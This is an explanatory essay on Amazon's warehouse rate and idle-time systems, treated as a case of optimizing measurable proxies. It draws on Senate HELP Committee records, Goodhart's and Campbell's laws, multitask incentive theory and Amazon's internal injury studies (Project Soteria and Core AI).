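# Warehouse rate systems as a case of optimizing measurable proxies for productivity

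## What do warehouse rate systems measure, and in what sense are the measures proxies?

A warehouse rate system combines software and management rules to count how many items each worker handles in an hour, compare the count with a target and report the comparison to managers. The count comes from barcode scanners. In a fulfillment center, a warehouse that stores goods and ships them to online customers, workers scan most of what they handle, so the employer gets a timed record of the work as a by-product. Managers use the record to run the building and to decide whom to coach, warn or dismiss.

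These systems are an example of a general problem in which an organization wants something that is hard to measure, measures something related instead, and then rewards or punishes people based on that measurement. Economists and sociologists have studied the problem for decades, and researchers who train AI systems on numerical objectives now face it too.

Amazon adopted an existing practice. Operators of grocery and retail distribution centers have long used "engineered labor standards", which are expected times for each task that an engineer derives from time studies. Software companies such as Manhattan Associates and Blue Yonder sell programs that score workers against these standards. It is much less clear how many of those operators discipline workers based on the scores, and how strictly, because few have had to disclose their records.

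Amazon has had to disclose some of its internal records. The fullest account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 people and obtained 285 documents from the company. Amazon rejected the report in a published reply, calling it selective and outdated and noting that 135 people are a tiny fraction of a US workforce of more than 800,000. Its lawyers had already complained, in letters included in the HELP Committee's *Documents Produced by Amazon*, that the Committee's website asked only for stories of how the company fails its workers. These objections count against any claim about how common an experience is, but they matter less for claims about what the system records, because photographs of screens, internal spreadsheets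 and Amazon's own letters mostly agree on that.

### A picker's shift in the record

Picking means taking ordered items off a shelf and putting them in a bin. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, the shelf is a tall container that a robot brings to the workstation. The following sequence combines accounts that workers gave the Senate HELP Committee. The picker scans a badge and starts work. A container arrives, the picker finds the item, scans it, turns and drops it in the bin, and a timer on the screen resets to zero. Of four robotic-warehouse pickers who told the Committee their targets, three gave 350 items an hour and one gave 450. To meet a target of 350, a picker must pick an item about every ten seconds, or 3,150 items in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

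Some stations display the target and the running result side by side. When scans stop, a bar on the manager's screen turns from gray to blue. Workers may also receive a message during the shift with their standing. One packer learned this way that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour between 6 and 11 a.m. and ranked eighth among 63. On Thursdays a kiosk displays each worker's percentile for the week.

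Underneath all this is a list of the times at which a person scanned something, and Amazon derives its main measures from that list.

Rate is the number of units a worker handles per hour. In a letter to Senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey and Representative Joseph Kennedy III, Amazon (2020) described it as units scanned or packed per hour, depending on the task. Within the company, "rate" means both the target and the result, so it helps to separate the expected rate from the actual rate, as the Committee does. Rates mean little outside a particular job and building. For a warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts, Amazon gave pick targets of 21, 31 and 36 items an hour, roughly a tenth of what the pickers in robotic warehouses reported.

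In manufacturing, takt time means the pace of production that would meet customer demand. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon uses the term for the number of seconds between one scan and the next.

Unknown idle time is time with no recorded work and no accepted reason. Amazon's lawyers gave slightly different definitions of it in two 2024 letters to the Senate HELP Committee. In April they described a worker who is logged out of the workstation software for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, either in one 30-minute gap or in at least two 15-minute gaps. In June they added inactivity while logged in. They also said that practice varies, and that some sites log idle time only for the workers who have the most of it in a shift. A talk with a manager, a mechanical failure or a bathroom break can count as a valid reason, and the time is then "exempted".

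Amazon logs time off task once a worker has accumulated more than one hour of unknown idle time in a shift. In 2020, the count started after five minutes without a scan.

Rate and takt time express the same quantity in different ways. If a worker scans N items in T seconds, the actual rate is 3,600 × N/T items per hour and the average takt time is T/N seconds per item, so each is 3,600 divided by the other. This holds only if T covers the same period in both measures, and there is some reason to doubt that it does.

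The doubt comes from Apollo, a program that low-level managers use to audit their slowest workers. One of its screens concerns a stower, a worker who puts incoming goods into the containers. Amazon expects the stower to be able to name a rate of 250 units an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. But a scan every 12 seconds makes 300 units an hour. At that pace, 250 units take 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes of every hour unexplained.

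Whether the two targets are compatible depends on how the system treats pauses, which the Senate HELP Committee does not say. If takt time covers only active work, the ten minutes are left for stretching, drinking water or waiting for a jammed conveyor. A packer's targets near St. Louis fit this reading, though that may be coincidence. The packer's card allotted 37 seconds to a box and the target was 80 boxes an hour, which comes to a little over 49 minutes of work. But a worker elsewhere told the Committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less across his entire shift, including bathroom trips, machine faults and conversations. If pauses count this way, a stower who hits exactly 250 an hour averages 14.4 seconds and misses the takt time target. To meet both targets, the stower would have to reach 300 an hour and work even faster to make up for every pause.

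### From the numbers to a write-up

Amazon's formal procedure for slow work is the Structured Productivity Performance Review. Its lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee in September 2024 that managers compare each eligible worker's performance in a week with that of others doing the same work in the same building. The slowest five percent may receive negative feedback (a write-up). Only entry-level fulfillment center staff are eligible, and only once they have worked 160 hours in all and at least five hours that week in a job the review covers. The manager must first hold a "seek to understand" conversation, and faulty equipment, a meeting with a supervisor or a visit to first aid excuses the worker. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

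*Declaration of Alexsis Stephens* (Stephens, 2020), a sworn statement to a federal court by an Amazon human resources director, gives more detail on how the system worked before the pandemic. Software drafted proposed warnings for everyone at or below the fifth percentile. Workers did not see these proposals, which managers reviewed weekly, frequently exempting many of the people listed. Amazon set the target at the 25th percentile of the previous five weeks, so three quarters of workers were already meeting it. A worker at the 15th percentile therefore missed the target but was not eligible for a write-up. Both thresholds depended on the group's performance, so some workers would be in the bottom five percent even if everyone worked faster.

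A 2020 internal document narrowed the group further, to people in the bottom five percent whose actual rate was at most half the expected rate. The Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

Amazon says dismissals by this route are rare, affecting 0.06 percent of its entry-level staff in North American fulfillment in a given week. That would come to about 3 percent of the average headcount over 52 weeks, or less if the weekly figure excludes the holiday peak, when Amazon pauses write-ups.

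Idle time can lead to discipline separately from rate. Stephens said this could happen only to the person with the most time off task in each job and shift, and only above 30 minutes. Amazon's lawyers wrote in 2024 that idle time has no automatic adverse consequence. A spreadsheet that the company gave the Senate HELP Committee records a case in which a warning followed a conversation with the employee. On December 22, 2023, an employee at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and attributed it to several restroom trips. The manager exempted 14 minutes for walking to and from the restroom and issued a first written warning for the other 34, which is well below the hour at which Amazon starts to log time off task.

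In at least one warehouse, more people lost their jobs over idle time than over rate. Amazon reported that of about 3,800 employees at Fall River, 25 lost their jobs over time off task and two over missed targets in 2020 up to October 21. The comparison is skewed because Amazon had suspended performance management from March 18 to October 6.

### The dispute over the word "quota"

Amazon has said for years that it has no quotas, though its wording has changed. It called the idea a misconception in 2022, said in 2023 that it does not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets, and said in 2024 that it has no "fixed quotas". According to The Star's *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims* (2024), the company says that it evaluates performance over longer periods and considers a worker's experience and how others at the site are doing. In its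 reply to the Senate report, Amazon adds that it bases expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so that it asks only for what the vast majority already manage.

The Senate HELP Committee calls this position "semantic, not substantive". It grants that very little is fixed, because the numbers differ by building, job and season. But hundreds of workers told the committee that they must meet numerical targets and are disciplined when they cannot. One supplied a photograph of a whiteboard listing targets of 250 an hour for small boxes and 600 for machine-sealed envelopes, and committee staff saw a similar board on a tour in Sparrows Point, Maryland. Senator Warren's office (2020) had earlier contrasted the company's statement that it "does not use quotas" with its later letter giving the Fall River pick targets.

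Hourly targets exist, since Amazon listed some of them. By Amazon's description, missing one is not enough for a write-up, because a worker's rank decides. But Amazon also wrote in 2020 that it takes corrective action only against people who miss their targets and are in the bottom three to five percent, so missing a target was one of the conditions for discipline. "No fixed quotas" is a defensible description of such a system, but the claim that Amazon does not require workers to meet targets is much harder to defend, at least for the rules of 2020.

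### What the numbers stand in for

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a goal that is harder to measure, called the true goal. Every true goal belongs to a particular person or group. Amazon's shareholders want profit, and its customers want the right item, undamaged and on time. Workers want to earn their wages and stay healthy, and a safety regulator wants few injuries. Units per hour is a proxy for something Amazon wants, and it may or may not serve the other groups' goals.

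An omitted dimension is something that matters to the outcome but is not part of the proxy. The St. Louis packer had the same 37 seconds for a box with one item as for a box with 20 or 30, so her target omitted the size of the order. Rate also omits the strain of reaching for a high shelf, and it omits accuracy, although Amazon tracks errors in a separate review.

Several proxies link a scan to the company's profit. A scan is evidence that a person handled an item. Scans over an hour give units per hour, which stands in for what the worker contributed. Units per hour feeds into cost per unit, which stands in for profit. Managers answer to their own superiors for cost per unit. The Senate HELP Committee obtained one warehouse's daily spreadsheet, with references to more than 60 sites, that tracks how many packages move through the building and the cost of moving each one. The labor part of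 that cost is the hourly wage divided by the rate. At an assumed wage of $20, a stower who handles 250 units an hour costs 8 cents a unit, and one who handles 300 costs 6.7 cents.

Wage divided by rate gives the labor cost per item, but it leaves out the costs of injury claims, hiring replacements, and returns of wrong items. Those costs come later and can fall under another budget. Pain that a worker endures without reporting does not appear in the accounts at all.

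The two sides also disagree about how much individual pace matters to the business. The Committee argues that faster workers move products through the network faster, which makes money. Amazon replies that quick delivery comes from keeping goods closer to customers and cutting out steps, not from pushing people harder. Even if Amazon is right about delivery, managers still have a reason to want a higher rate, because it lowers the wage cost per item.

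A number that tracks a goal well can stop doing so once people act on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to statistical relations involving the money supply, which had looked stable until the authorities tried to use them to set policy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976): the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *"Improving Ratings"* (1997), an article by the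 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

Strathern's sentence is catchier than the older ones, but it also makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote of a tendency and Campbell of pressures that grow with use, and these weaker claims are safer to apply to a warehouse. After Amazon attaches a target to a picker's rate, 350 scans an hour still mean that about 350 items left the shelf. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt the next inference, from the count to cost and profit, because some ways of raising the count add costs elsewhere. Campbell's law also applies to the work itself, since a picker who takes a shortcut to meet the target has changed how the job gets done.

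## Why can rewarding what is measured reduce what is not?

Attention spent on one part of a job is often unavailable for the others, so a worker under pressure to handle more items may neglect work that isn't measured. An incomplete measure would do little damage if workers could always handle more items by working harder and do everything else as before. Economists have worked out when workers can't do both, starting from this limit on attention.

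Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a 1975 essay, argues informally that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. His examples, as summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Reward Systems*, come from politics, war, business and the public sector. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding one goal while hoping for another can be sensible, since many organizations have to serve two contradictory goals at once. If they are right, a warehouse that preaches safety but rewards speed may have made a compromise, possibly a bad one, rather than a mistake.

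An employer cannot work out from either position how strongly to reward what it can count. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls Kerr's article "rather thin on suggestions" for other ways to motivate people. He and Paul Milgrom had tried to fill that gap with a formal model.

### Two tasks and one count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils are tested in basic skills but not in creative thinking. In a warehouse, the measured task could be picking fast, which the scanner records, and the unmeasured one could be lifting carefully. Here e₁ is the attention the worker gives to speed, and e₂ is the attention given to care.

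In the simplest version, how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, e₁ + e₂, so an extra unit of care is exactly as tiring as an extra unit of speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do not dislike all work. Up to some total, T, the worker is content to keep busy without special reward. Beyond T, each further unit is more tiring than the one before.

The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured output. Measured output equals e₁ plus random error and does not depend on e₂. If α is zero, the worker earns only the fixed wage.

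For the worker, one more unit of speed earns α, while one more unit of care is equally burdensome and earns nothing. As long as α is above zero, the worker therefore gains by shifting attention from care to speed until no care remains. A larger α increases the worker's total effort, but all of the increase goes into speed. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide T between them as the employer asks.

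In an invented example, a worker on a fixed wage puts in a total effort T of 8 units, with 4 going to speed (e₁) and 4 to care (e₂). The value of the work is e₁ × e₂, so it is worth 16, and it would be worth nothing if either were zero. Under a piece rate, the worker raises total effort to 10 units but puts all 10 into speed, so the work is worth nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a contractor remodeling a house. Timely completion is measurable, while courtesy and attention to detail are not, and the job has no value to the homeowner without them. Among the contracts they study, in which pay rises in a straight line with the measure, the best one has no bonus for finishing on time. Earlier theory had explained weak incentives mainly by risk. People dislike pay that depends on luck, so an employer who ties pay to an erratic measure has to compensate them. The contractor result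 holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

The employer also cannot restore the balance by adjusting the reward for the one thing it measures. Corts (2007) argues that when salespeople also look after customers, a firm that measures only sales cannot change how they divide their effort between the two.

The result is extreme because the two tasks compete for every unit of attention. In a milder version, both tasks receive some attention, but more of one makes the other more tiring. If the measure contains no random error, the best reward is then

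α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of speed, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of care. In the fraction, C₁₂ is the rise in the worker's marginal cost of care when speed increases, and C₂₂ is the rise when care itself increases. The fraction equals the amount of care that each extra unit of speed displaces, so the employer should pay for speed at its value minus the value of the displaced care. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 10 cents and displaces half a unit of care. If a unit of care is worth 12 cents, the best reward is 4 cents. If care is worth more than 20 cents, the best reward is negative, and the employer would want to charge people for working fast. Because workers can always slow down without losing anything, a reward of zero may then be the best practical choice, even though the scanner measures speed perfectly.

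An employer can therefore get more care from a worker in two ways. It can reward care directly, even if care is poorly measured, or it can weaken the reward for speed, so that the worker loses less pay by taking care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model explained several practices of real firms. Piece rates were fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that used them tended to monitor quality closely. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople on fixed wages where individual performance was hard to assess, and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. These patterns fit the model, but they are comparisons between firms that may differ in other ways, and they do not show workers shifting attention from one task to another.

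In this kind of model, the advice to keep incentives weak depends on the worker being able to turn the job down, which means the employer ends up paying for any burden the job imposes. Both sides then benefit from finding the best contract, "but not necessarily in practice", as Holmström adds. An employer that does not bear the losses when care declines has much less reason to keep incentives weak.

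### Seconds per item

Arithmetic shows the same conflict when care takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a picker takes 12 seconds per item, from scan to scan, using the lifting technique the warehouse teaches, and 9 seconds when lifting hurriedly. The picker works without pauses and cannot save time anywhere else.

At a target of 282 items an hour, the picker has 12.8 seconds for each item, which is enough time to use the technique on every item and have more than three minutes left in the hour. At 341 items an hour, the picker has only 10.6 seconds for each. Using the technique on all 341 items would take 68 minutes, so no picker can do that and meet the target.

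| Target (items an hour) | Seconds per item | Largest share of items lifted as taught |
|---|---|---|
| 282 | 12.8 | 100% |
| 300 | 12.0 | 100% |
| 341 | 10.6 | 52% |
| 400 | 9.0 | 0% |

Raising the target from 282 to 300 does not reduce care. Every further increase reduces it, and at 400 the pickers no longer use the technique at all. A manager who saw no harm from the first increase could easily conclude that the next one was safe too. Retraining the pickers at 341 would also do little, because they already know the technique but lack the time for it.

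In a real warehouse the limit would be less sharp. Items differ in weight, shelves differ in height, and an experienced picker may save a few seconds without spending less time on the lift. Injury records are needed to determine whether higher rates lead to more injuries.

### A threat of dismissal is not a piece rate

Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model best suits piece rates and commissions. Amazon's procedure for slow work relies on write-ups and the possibility of dismissal, which create different incentives.

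Under a piece rate, every extra item earns the same amount. Under a minimum enforced by dismissal, an extra item matters a great deal to a worker just below the minimum and not at all to one well above it. The worker described earlier willingly gives 8 units of attention. A minimum of 5 units of speed leaves 3 for care, which the worker has no reason to withhold, while a minimum of 8 leaves none. In the same model, even a tiny piece rate eliminates care, so a low minimum does less damage than a small piece rate, and a high minimum does as much. A minimum also affects workers unevenly, because only the slow ones have to give something up to meet it.

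Thresholds also create timing problems. Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the month is nearly over and the target is out of reach or already met, the salesperson can gain by holding back sales and counting them toward the next month. A salesperson whose pay rises by the same amount with each sale has no such reason to delay.

Amazon's threshold for a write-up is relative, so a worker cannot know beforehand which pace is safe and has a reason to stay some distance above the bottom. If colleagues do the same, the threshold rises. Comparing workers with their colleagues has the advantage of filtering out bad luck that everyone shares, such as a slow week for the whole building. But Holmström warns that where people work together, it can also damage cooperation or lead to collusion.

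The low dismissal figures that Amazon reports are compatible with a strong incentive as well as a weak one. In 1975 the economist James Mirrlees constructed an example in which an employer gets almost ideal effort by combining a very lenient standard with a very harsh penalty for anyone who falls below it. The employer hardly ever has to impose the penalty, because the threat of it works. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and it requires penalties that can be as severe as the employer likes, but it is enough to show that a strong incentive can produce few dismissals.

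Mirrlees's example also depends on the worker having a single task, which may not be true in a warehouse. With only one task, a very low result is almost conclusive evidence of slacking. In a job with two tasks, a low count can also come from someone who lifts every item as taught. An employer that disciplines this person is punishing the behavior it asked for. *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A* (Skaggs, Manz and colleagues, 2018) describes this pattern as potentially even more self-defeating than the one Kerr identified.

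People also respond to measures that carry no formal penalty. Employees want to make a good impression, and an indicator on a screen shows them what management is looking at. According to Holmström, this desire to impress distorts effort much as bonuses do, because some parts of a job are more visible than others. A picker who has never had a write-up may still speed up after a message about the week's ranking.

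### Distortion

So far the measure has recorded one task and missed the other. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), the economist George Baker considers a more general case, in which many actions affect the measure, each to a different degree. He describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the worker's control. Distortion is how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that serve the employer's goal.

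In Holmström's compact version, one unit of action 1 adds p₁ to the employer's goal and g₁ to the measure, and one unit of action 2 adds p₂ and g₂. The measure is free of distortion if the g's are proportional to the p's, so that an action that adds twice as much to the goal also adds twice as much to the measure. The absolute sizes of the g's do not matter, because the employer can compensate by changing the reward per unit of the measure.

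In his simplest case, a unit of either action raises the measure by one, but only action 1 has any value. Suppose each action costs the worker half the square of its amount. With a reward of α per unit, the worker does α units of each action, which raises the employer's goal by α and costs the worker α² in total. A reward of 1 would be ideal if the measure counted only action 1, but here value and cost are both 1, so there is no surplus. The best available reward is ½, which leaves a surplus of ¼, compared with ½ for a measure of action 1 alone. Distortion therefore halves the possible surplus, even though the measure contains no random error.

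More generally, under the same assumption about costs, the p's and the g's can be drawn as two arrows, and the share of the possible surplus that the best reward can achieve is the squared cosine of the angle between them. That share is all of the surplus if the arrows point the same way, half at 45 degrees (the case just described), and none at a right angle.

This is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law. If nobody takes the useless action at first, the measure and the goal are perfectly correlated, and past data would give no warning. Once a reward of any size is in place, half of the measured output contributes nothing to the goal. To judge a proxy, an employer therefore has to work out how each available action would affect both the measure and the goal, which a high correlation in last year's records does not show. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and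 Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar mismatch in AI systems, where it becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

Rewarding even an accurate measure can reduce the work it leaves out. A barcode scanner counts items very reliably, which makes units per hour attractive as a measure and largely within workers' control. Holmström argues that such measures often cover only part of the job, and that incentives tied to them should then be weak precisely because people can raise them so easily.

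An earlier article by Baker, from 1992, deals with circumstances that the worker can see and the employer cannot. A box may be heavy or light, or an order large or small. The worker can adapt to each case, but the measure is the same for all of them. The St. Louis packer's fixed time per box was such a measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the two problems are mathematically the same, since packing a small order and packing a large one can count as two tasks.

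The p's also depend on whose goal they describe, since lifting faster may help a manager's budget but harm the picker's back.

### Diverting effort and faking the number

A rising count can be misleading in two ways that call for different remedies. A picker who stops lifting carefully to go faster has diverted effort, but the count is still accurate because the additional items did leave the shelf. A picker who found a way to scan the same item twice would be faking the number, since the count would rise without another item being picked.

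People have falsified performance measures on a large scale outside warehouses. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers tracked daily how many products each branch sold to existing customers. As the sales goals became tighter, some branch managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but led to $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. In Atlanta's public schools, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

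Most of the argument about school tests, however, concerns diversion. A teacher who drops discussion to drill arithmetic produces real gains in arithmetic. Holmström sees a similar problem in the oil company BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company pushed its exploration arm for measurable results, and the oil discoveries were real, but he thinks this pressure probably contributed to the accident by compromising safety.

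Holmström's mathematical model treats faking as one more action, which raises the measure and adds nothing to the goal, though he adds that people may have a moral dislike of it that enough pressure can overcome. The difference between faking and diverting effort from unmeasured tasks matters more to someone running a warehouse, because the two need different remedies. Audits and better scanners can catch false scans, but they do nothing about careless lifting, because the count is still correct. To deal with diversion, the employer has to measure the neglected task, protect time for it or reduce the pressure on speed.

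A picker can game the rate without falsifying anything by taking only the easy items and leaving the awkward ones to colleagues. The picker's personal count is accurate, but the warehouse ships no more than before.

### When an incomplete measure does no harm

In the theory, rewarding a measured task also helps an unmeasured one if doing one makes the other easier for the worker. A picker who keeps the containers tidy may find items faster and also reach less awkwardly, so pressure for speed would encourage tidiness. In the formula for α, the amount of care displaced then becomes negative, and the best reward rises above the value of speed alone. It is not enough that the company needs both speed and care to make a profit, because that need does not make either task easier for the worker.

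Measuring the omitted task too can solve the problem if the second measure carries enough weight. When any attention given to one task is taken from the other, workers will give all of it to the better-rewarded task unless the rewards are equal. Amazon reviews errors separately, but that does not establish whether it penalizes an error as heavily as a slow hour. If care is measured poorly, strong rewards for it would depend heavily on luck, so the employer has to weaken the rewards for both care and speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable work to one person and the rest to another where possible. They concede that this may be impossible for speed and attention to detail, which a warehouse worker has to combine in the same lift.

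A target may also be low enough to leave room for everything else, as at 282 items an hour in the example above.

Finally, the worker may care about the unmeasured task anyway. Teachers teach more than the test covers, and a picker wants to avoid a back injury. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of activities that workers value for their own sake suggests that a worker spends time on such an activity until the last minute of it is worth as much as the reward that minute would earn on the measured task. Personal concern therefore preserves some care, but less as the reward for speed grows. It protects least where the benefit of care is uncertain or far off. A strained shoulder, unlike an injury from a dropped box, may take months to develop, while the picker has to meet the target today.

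## Does pressure to work faster cause more injuries?

In 2020, Amazon suspended discipline for slow work for more than six months, and its warehouse workers got hurt less often that year. One team of Amazon analysts concluded that the suspension had helped reduce injuries. Another team later found that Amazon's faster workers have fewer injuries than its slower ones. Pressure to work faster probably causes some injuries, but nobody has reliably measured how many.

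Broadly, American employers must record a work injury if it needs more than first aid, restricts what the worker can do or keeps the worker away from work (a "lost-time" injury). Analysts usually compare recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. According to Retail Brew (2023), musculoskeletal disorders, such as sprains and lower-back injuries, made up 55 percent of the recordable injuries in Amazon's 2022 safety report.

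### Project Soteria

In May 2020 Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why injuries had fallen. The team included company safety staff and two Ohio State University professors who specialize in musculoskeletal disorders. Its reports, which appear in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, cover 422,895 employees over the first 28 weeks of 2020.

According to the Senate HELP Committee, total injuries fell 40 percent from 2019 levels. Soteria found a smaller drop when it compared the first 11 weeks of 2020 with the following 29. The rate for all injuries fell 29 percent, from 30.4 to 21.5, and the rate for recordable injuries fell 25 percent, from 7.2 to 5.4.

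The team used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a reported injury changed with each of 42 variables while the others stayed the same. The variables included each worker's age, experience, hours, pace and past injuries, the weight the worker lifted and the number of local Covid-19 cases. The number of orders, the pace of work and the total weight lifted had some of the strongest links with injury. Of eight policy changes, unlimited unpaid leave reduced injuries the most, followed by a new way of giving first aid and then the pause in write-ups. A temporary pay rise made almost no difference.

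The team also compared workers in robotic warehouses by their disciplinary record. Those without a write-up had a 0.51 percent chance of injury. The chance was 1.02 percent after a first write-up for slow work and 1.2 percent after a second or final one. These figures are probably per week, since the team organized its data by worker and week.

The team doubted that these workers got hurt because they sped up. Workers written up for errors, who have a reason to slow down, had a similar chance of injury, at 1.1 percent. The team therefore suspected that stress and the fear of losing a job were the cause. If so, pressure can injure people even when it does not make them work faster.

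A sore shoulder could also explain both figures. It makes a worker slower and clumsier, which can lead to either kind of write-up, and it may be recorded as an injury a few weeks later. In that case, the injury led to the write-up. Comparing workers with and without write-ups cannot rule this out.

Soteria's finding about leave has a similar weakness. For a typical full-time employee, having 15 more hours of leave remaining (unpaid leave, paid leave and vacation combined) was associated with a 15 percent lower chance of a reported injury. But people in pain use up their leave, so a low balance may be an early sign of an injury rather than a cause.

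The team took the 15 percent from a type of regression that it labeled "not a causal model". The version in its appendix estimates each kind of leave separately. Fifteen more hours of vacation correspond to about 30 percent lower odds of injury, 15 more hours of paid leave to about 15 percent, and 15 more hours of unpaid leave, which Amazon expanded in the spring of 2020, to little more than 1 percent. Yet the team's causal model had ranked unlimited unpaid leave first among the policies, so the two methods give different results for how much unpaid leave matters.

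Tiredness at the end of a shift does not seem to be the main cause of injuries. Only 16.5 percent of injuries happened in the last two and a half hours of a shift, compared with the 20.8 percent expected if they were spread evenly over the day. But more than a quarter of the injuries had no recorded time, and a strain that builds up over weeks has no clear starting time.

### What else changed that spring

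Amazon changed many things within a few weeks, and the Soteria team listed them with their dates.

| Date in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|
| Early March | Amazon stops monitoring rates |
| March 6 to April 30 | Unlimited unpaid leave |
| March 15 to May 30 | $2 an hour extra, and double pay for overtime |
| From March 18 | No write-ups for slow work or for errors |
| From March 23 | Online orientation for new employees |
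| From April 1 | Social distancing, staggered shifts, no group meetings |
| From April 14 | First-aid rooms close, and medical staff go to the worker |
| From May 1 | More flexible voluntary time off |
| Throughout the spring | Amazon announces 175,000 new jobs |

Unlimited leave, the pay rise and the pause in write-ups began in three successive weeks. Amazon introduced all three across its operations, so there is no comparison group of its warehouses where write-ups continued as before. A model can still attribute part of the fall in injuries to each change, but only by using the small differences in when they began.

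Some of the changes may have lowered the count of injuries without making anyone safer. The Soteria team suspected that workers reported fewer aches and minor injuries once they could no longer walk to a first-aid room. If this were the main reason for the fall, recordable injuries, which are more serious, should have dropped much less than total injuries. They dropped by 25 percent and the total by 29 percent, so underreporting of minor complaints probably explains only a small part of the fall. Low stock also made the work easier in one respect, because workers could reach into emptier bins with less effort.

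Injuries rose again in week 19, in early May, while write-ups for slow work were still suspended. The pause alone was evidently not enough to keep injuries at their lowest level. The team pointed out that write-ups for behavior and attendance were climbing at the time, but Amazon had also ended unlimited leave on April 30, in week 18. Either change could account for the rise.

One comparison between types of warehouse does support the idea that the pause reduced injuries. Warehouses for bulkier goods had relied less on write-ups for speed and errors, so they had less to gain when Amazon suspended the write-ups. Injuries there fell by 33 percent, less than elsewhere. But the work in these buildings also differs in other ways, and the team said only that the write-ups could explain the smaller drop.

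The team also used its model to estimate how fast people could work without more injuries. For pickers in robotic warehouses, the team calculated that the rate could rise from 283 to 341 items an hour at the same risk. Amazon would have to fill every position and raise the average balance of unpaid leave sevenfold. It would also issue eight times as many write-ups, even though the team had linked write-ups to twice the risk. For packers, the model more than doubled the rate at no added risk, but the team called this infeasible for several common packing jobs. These results are a reason to distrust the model's estimates for conditions far from those Amazon had tried.

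### Comparisons outside Amazon's warehouses

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021) includes some comparisons that Soteria lacked. The center is a coalition of labor unions that criticizes Amazon, but its injury figures come from records employers filed with the federal safety regulator.

Recordable injuries in Amazon's warehouses fell 28 percent, from 9.0 per 100 full-time workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020. The rate in Walmart's warehouses barely changed, from 3.1 to 3.0. Walmart's warehouses operated through the same pandemic, so Amazon's drop probably came from something particular to Amazon, possibly the pause, the leave or any other item in the table. But Walmart's rate started at only a third of Amazon's, which left it less room to improve.

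Delivery drivers are a rougher comparison. Most drivers who deliver Amazon's packages work for contractors, and according to the Strategic Organizing Center, they got no comparable relief from pressure in 2020. Their injury rate fell only about 4 percent, from 13.9 to 13.3, while their lost-time injuries rose 25 percent.

Drivers remained under pressure and their injuries did not fall, which is consistent with the idea that easing the pressure protected warehouse workers. But driving is a different job, and demand for home delivery soared that year. The figures also cover only the 129 or so contractors that filed reports, which had just over 6,000 workers and may not be typical.

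The warehouse figures are therefore moderately good evidence that something in Amazon's package of changes prevented injuries, but much weaker evidence that the pause in discipline did.

### The plan to space out the robots, and Core AI's reply

In robotic warehouses, containers often arrive at a worker's station one directly after another. In 2022, based on its later work, the Soteria team recommended a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container, which would give workers short rests and reduce the number of movements in a shift. Amazon's head of workplace safety had already asked Core AI, another internal group made up of economists, engineers and scientists, to review Soteria's work. Core AI advised against a trial of the longer gaps, and Amazon dropped the idea.

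Core AI examined records from May 2020 to March 2022, covering about 10.2 million working days of pickers and 13.9 million of stowers. Workers who averaged 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The pattern remained after the analysts controlled for age, experience, gender, warehouse and date. Among pickers, working 10 units an hour faster was associated with 0.37 fewer recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. A warehouse's average pace had no clear relation to its injuries.

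Core AI's explanation was "frailty", a person's intrinsic likelihood of injury. It suggested that less skilled workers tend to be both slower and more easily injured. On this view, fast workers would get hurt less often at any pace, so their speed isn't what protects them.

An injury can also slow a worker down. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate HELP Committee that he picked 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder and only 55 afterward. Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it matched each worker's pace with injuries on the same day. It acknowledged that some people may slow down before they report an injury, which would make slow work look dangerous.

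Core AI also had no data on targets, so it could not test its suggestion that workers with a high target might rush and get hurt more often per unit. Its comparison of fast and slow workers therefore does not show whether Amazon's expectations cause injuries.

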